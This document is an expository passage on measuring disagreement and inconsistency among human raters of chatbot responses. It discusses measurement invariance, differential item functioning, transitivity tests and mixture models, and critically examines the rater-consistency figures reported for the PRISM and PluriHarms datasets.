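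PAL uses a rater's position to predict what she in particular will like, whereas Community Notes uses it to discount approval that her position already explains. A developer could apply the Community Notes approach to chatbot responses and reward those that raters with different tastes all find good. This would need ratings from identified raters who have each judged many responses. It would also need a network that predicts each response's equivalent of the note effect from its text, since most responses in training data get too few ratings to estimate it directly. If only one side rates a response, the method can't separate the response's quality from its position, because either could produce the same high ratings.

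## Testing whether raters judge on the same dimension

A shared-space model gives every rater a position, even if some raters were answering a different question from the others. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) observe in *Position* that "helpful" may mean informative to one rater, emotionally supportive to another and actionable to a third. Suppose a student asks a chatbot what to do after failing an exam. The first rater would look for the resit rules, the second for sympathy and the third for a study plan. Even if each rater applied her own reading carefully and consistently, pooling their labels would mix three criteria.

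### Same structure, same weights, same zero

A question has *measurement invariance* if it measures the same thing, on the same scale, in different groups of people. Psychologists usually test this with several questions about one quality. Suppose two groups of raters score each response for accuracy, kindness and practicality as well as for helpfulness. In the standard model, the average answer of group g to question q about response y is

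answer = c_qg + w_qg · h(y)

where h(y) is the response's position on the underlying quality. The weight w_qg is how much the answer rises with that quality, and c_qg is the answer when the quality is zero. Researchers fit the model with separate values for each group, then require more and more of the values to match, and check at each step whether the fit gets clearly worse.

| Level | What must match | How "helpful" could fail |
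|---|---|---|
| Same structure (configural) | Which questions depend on the same quality | Helpfulness goes with accuracy in one group and with kindness in the other |
| Same weights (metric) | Also w_qg | Both groups' scores rise with the same quality, but one group's helpfulness scores rise faster |
| Same zero (scalar) | Also c_qg | One group scores every response half a point lower for helpfulness |

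A difference in where groups place the scale's zero point is the easiest to correct, because it cancels out of pairwise choices, just as an individual rater's leniency does. With graded comparisons, researchers can test whether "much better" means the same to two groups by comparing a model that fits one set of thresholds for everyone with a model that fits a separate set for each group. A difference in structure is much more serious, because the groups' numbers measure different things and no rescaling will make them comparable.

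HelpSteer2-Preference collected roughly the right kind of ratings, for helpfulness and four other qualities. The test also requires knowing each rater's group.

### Finding the responses that groups score differently

Projects that ask raters only one question about each pair can use a method from educational testing. A test question shows *differential item functioning* (DIF) if equally able people from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. To check for DIF by gender and, separately, by race, *Measuring student understanding in quantum computing* (2026) estimates each question's difficulty separately for two groups, puts the estimates on a common scale, and tests whether they are equal.

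For preference labels, responses take the place of test questions, and latent scores take the place of difficulties. Researchers first fit common scores,

P(A over B) = σ[u(A) − u(B)]

and then separate scores for each group g,

P(A over B) = σ[u_g(A) − u_g(B)]

Suppose 100 raters in each group compare a response that lists the resit rules with one that consoles the student. The first group chooses the rules 70 times and the second group 40 times. Fitting the same scores to both groups predicts 55% for each, while fitting separate scores reproduces both results but requires estimating one extra number. Twice the gain in log-likelihood from separate scores is 18.5. If the groups shared the same scores, a gain that large would occur by chance about twice in 100,000 tries.

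A model with common scores also fits badly when groups differ only in how consistently they choose, so it should give each group its own noise level. In this example, extra noise could lower 70% towards 50%, but not to 40%.

Training data for reward models rarely contain enough comparisons to estimate a separate score for each response in each group of raters. Researchers can instead start with scores shared by all raters and let a group's scores differ from them only according to a few features of the response, such as whether it opens with sympathy. They can then check whether this improves predictions for pairs they held back. To find out how much improvement to expect by chance, they can shuffle raters between the groups, keeping each rater's labels together, and repeat the analysis.

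*PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026) comes close to this test with human raters. The researchers had 100 people in the United States rate how harmful 150 prompts were, from 0 to 100, and recorded the raters' backgrounds and values. A trait alone can only shift all of a person's ratings up or down, as leniency does, so they also let traits change how much weight each kind of harm received, which is a form of DIF.

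This improved the fit even after a penalty for the extra parameters, but the individual effects were small. For instance, the coefficient for the effect of political affiliation on the weight of harm to children was only 0.032. The models also appear to treat 15,000 ratings from 100 people as independent, which would make small effects look more certain than they are.

### Different values or different readings

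A difference between groups doesn't explain itself. In the exam example, suppose each group's score for a response is

u_g(y) = w_g · information(y) + (1 − w_g) · support(y)

and w_g is higher in the first group. That group may value information more. Or it may take "helpful" to mean informative, while valuing support as much as anyone. Both explanations give the same w_g and so the same choices, however many labels the developer collects. They call for different responses, though. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest that personalisation may be appropriate if values differ, but that developers should fix the question if readings differ.

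Asking the same raters further questions can help to separate the two.

| Question | If only readings differ | If only values differ |
|---|---|---|
| Which response is more helpful? | Groups disagree | Groups disagree |
| Which gives more information? | Groups agree | Groups agree |
| Which would you rather receive? | Groups agree | Groups disagree |

The middle question checks whether both groups see the responses the same way. Giving raters a definition of "helpful" would be a weaker test, because the gap between the groups might close only because raters followed the instructions.

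Separate fits also need *anchor items*, which are responses that researchers assume both groups judge the same way. Without them, each group's scores have an arbitrary zero. Suppose responses A, B and C score 0, 1 and 2 in one group and 0, 2 and 3 in the other. With A as the anchor, the groups disagree about B and C. With B as the anchor, the second group's scores become −1, 1 and 2, which fit the choices equally well, but the groups now disagree only about A.

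PluriHarms gave its raters an example for each end of the scale, with a question about the weather in Seattle at 0 and a request for help with child trafficking at 100. These examples fix the ends, but each rater still has to decide what a 50 looks like. For helpfulness, an answer that ignores the question would be a fairly safe low-end example, because it fails under every reading of "helpful". For the same reason, it can't show which reading a rater is using. To find that out, raters have to compare answers that the readings would rank differently, such as a cold answer with the correct rules and a warm one with no rules.

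Interviews can suggest which readings of the question to look for. In a *cognitive interview*, a rater explains what she took the question to mean and how she reached her answer. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviewing 10 to 20 raters, alongside a DIF analysis, when a dataset is meant for wide use. People are not always right about their own reasons, so it's worth checking their explanations against their choices on new pairs.

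### One order or several

Researchers who don't know which groups to compare, or who gave each label, can still look for signs of several orders in the pooled choices. A single order with equal noise implies strong stochastic transitivity, so if A is ahead of B and B is ahead of C, A's lead over C should be at least as large as the larger of those two leads. The table applies this test, and a simpler test for cycles, to four invented sets of raters.

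| Raters | A over B | B over C | A over C | Strong transitivity | Cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank B, C, A | 60% | 100% | 60% | Fails | No |
| 60% rank A, B, C and 40% rank C, B, A | 60% | 60% | 60% | Holds | No |
| All share the order A, B, C, but C is ambiguous | 92% | 53% | 65% | Fails | No |
| A third each rank A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B | 67% | 67% | 33% | Fails | Yes |

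The third row follows Thurstone's law, with centres of 1, 0 and −0.2 and spreads of 0.5, 0.5 and 3. A single ambiguous response can therefore cause a violation, and raters with exactly opposite tastes can still pass the test. Cycles are better evidence against a single order, because unequal spreads alone can't produce them under Thurstone's law. However, most mixtures of tastes don't produce cycles either.

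The two groups in the second row may still judge on the same dimension. For example, both may order the responses from brief to long but prefer opposite ends. Testing this requires several choices from each rater, with a record of who made each choice.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, ran the transitivity test on choices made by seven language models. The models compared 50 items in each of four tasks: cities by population, isotopes by half-life, jokes, and people a self-driving car might hit. The last task came from the Moral Machine, an online experiment on moral dilemmas involving self-driving cars.

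For every set of three items, the researchers measured how far the choices fell short of strong transitivity. They then simulated choices based on a single ranking of the items, with a flexible curve in place of the logistic one, to see how large a shortfall chance would produce. The observed shortfall was larger in nearly every combination of model and task. It remained when they analysed each prompt wording and order of presentation separately.

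They also compared how well one order and several orders predict choices that the fit has not used. In their mixture model, the probability of choosing A over B is

P(A over B) = Σ_k π_k {α_k/2 + (1 − α_k) σ[u_k(A) − u_k(B)]}

In the model, each choice follows order k with probability π_k, and a choice that follows order k is a coin toss with probability α_k. The researchers withheld all comparisons for a fifth of the pairs, fitted the model to the rest, predicted the withheld results, and repeated this for each fifth. In most cases, a mixture of up to five orders predicted the results at least as well as a single order, with the largest gains on half-lives and the Moral Machine.

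However, several orders don't necessarily reflect several sets of values. In the population task, one language model ranked Denver third of the 50 cities in two of its orders and 41st in another. A city has only one population, so Chawla and colleagues interpret this as confusion about particular items. They also acknowledge that their method can't distinguish several orders from noise that is correlated across comparisons.

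They also fitted the mixture to human votes from the Moral Machine. The largest component, with a weight of 59%, tends to protect children and pregnant women. A second, at 26%, protects law-abiding people of high status, and a third has the remaining 15%. But they report transitivity tests and held-out predictions only for language models, so they haven't shown that a mixture predicts human votes better than a single order does. The votes were also pooled, so the 26% could be a minority of people or a view that many people take some of the time.

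The closest test on people's choices between written responses is probably Chen and colleagues' experiment with Reddit summaries. Extra prototypes barely helped in that experiment, but the raters had learned to apply a common standard.

### How often raters contradict themselves

All these tests assume that each rater has a preference to measure. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check this before deciding how to combine labels, because people also answer when they have no opinion or form one on the spot. They looked for evidence in PluriHarms and in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), for which 1,500 people from many countries rated chatbot responses. By design, PRISM gave them no guidelines on what makes a response good.

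The researchers looked for pairs of similar items rated by the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if its scores were at least 15 points apart on a scale of about 100. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (35.7%) were.

Both figures include differences that make sense. In PRISM, 135 of the 136 pairs had identical prompts, but only 65 had identical responses. A rater who finds one response better than another should score them differently. Only 44 pairs matched in prompt, response and model. In a robustness check in the paper's appendix, at the same similarity threshold, 24,138 of 43,933 pairs (55%) were inconsistent. These pairs probably include many with different responses to the same prompt. The paper's claim that a typical PRISM rater contradicted herself on more than half of her similar pairs seems to rest on this larger set.

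The PluriHarms figure comes from only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by up to 100 people. For four of those pairs, the researchers thought one prompt was more harmful. Based on the definitions in their appendix, about 106 of the 240 differences were in the direction they expected.

The three pairs that the researchers considered equivalent are a better test. In those pairs, 16.7% of the raters' scores differed by more than 30 points between the two versions. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. But raters as a group scored the first version 15 points higher, so the two may not have been as equivalent as the researchers believed.

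### What the inconsistent ratings mean

Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the 44 strictest PRISM cases by likely cause. They classified 25 (57%) as *non-attitudes*, answers from people with no real opinion. For example, one rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. They attributed 14 to constructed preferences, such as scores of 87 and 54 for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. Four looked like mistakes in doing the task, and one looked like a real but unsettled view.

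The 57% is a share of cases selected for being inconsistent, so it doesn't indicate how common non-attitudes are among ratings in general, as the researchers acknowledge. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine a stable preference about the content. They point out that all 18 cases with greetings and similar small talk were classified as non-attitudes, but their method made that result very likely. A rater might score "Hi there! How can I help you today?" inconsistently because her attention lapsed, or because she was unsure what a good greeting deserves on a 100-point scale.

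They report that filtering out the more inconsistent PluriHarms raters flipped the majority harm label for 18.6% of prompts and shifted average ratings by 13.2 points. The appendix suggests smaller effects. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half of raters changed the label for 17 of the 150 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it for 11. The reported 18.6% roughly matches the sum of these, 28 prompts, but only the 17 (11%) come from filtering out the inconsistent raters. Similarly, 13.2 points is the gap between the two halves, so dropping one half would shift the overall average by only about half as much.

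This analysis also uses "inconsistent" in a different sense, to describe a person whose ratings vary widely within a theme, such as self-harm, compared with random sets of her ratings. But PluriHarms includes prompts at many levels of harm. A rater who gives five prompts on a theme 30, 50, 70, 90 and 100 may be distinguishing mild from severe cases, yet she would look less consistent than a rater who gives them all 100.

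This could also explain part of their finding that consistent raters judge prompts more harshly (a correlation of −0.65 between inconsistency and average harm rating), because strict raters have less room to vary near the top of the scale. The flipped labels therefore show that the choice of raters matters, but they are weak evidence that the excluded raters had no stable views.

The results are also hard to apply to pairwise choices, because both datasets contain ratings. A rater who scores a response 87 one day and 54 another might prefer it to the same alternative both times, if her scores for the alternative also fell. No consistency check can detect a stable but unusual reading of the criterion. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean supportive would pass every retest, which is why Ghafouri and colleagues also recommend DIF analysis and interviews.

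### Replies to the argument

Ghafouri and colleagues consider several replies, including that better noise models could account for the inconsistency, for example by estimating each rater's reliability. They answer that raters with no opinion need different treatment from raters swayed by the wording, and that the errors lean towards lower harm ratings. The first point is convincing in principle, although a single inconsistent pair rarely shows which kind of rater produced it. The second depends on their measure of variation within themes.

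Carelessness could also account for some of the inconsistencies, since raters who pass attention checks can still have occasional lapses. The researchers argue that it isn't the full explanation, because the inconsistencies persist among raters who pass these checks and vary with wording and content.

They argue that even a small number of retests would help, in response to the objection that retests cost too much. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. They suggest repeating at least 15 to 20 items per rater, with 20 or more other items between each item and its repeat. A full study, with delayed retests, reworded questions, comparisons between groups and interviews, would add at least 50% to the cost.

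Ghafouri and colleagues leave two objections largely open. The first is that human feedback may become less important as developers train more on tasks with automatic checks, although the researchers expect it to remain central to safety training, personalisation and evaluation. The second is that inconsistent labels may do little harm in practice, because current methods already work well and many errors average out. The researchers answer that systematic errors may not average out, but they did not train a reward model on filtered labels, and they say it is an open question whether filtering or weighting labels would improve one.
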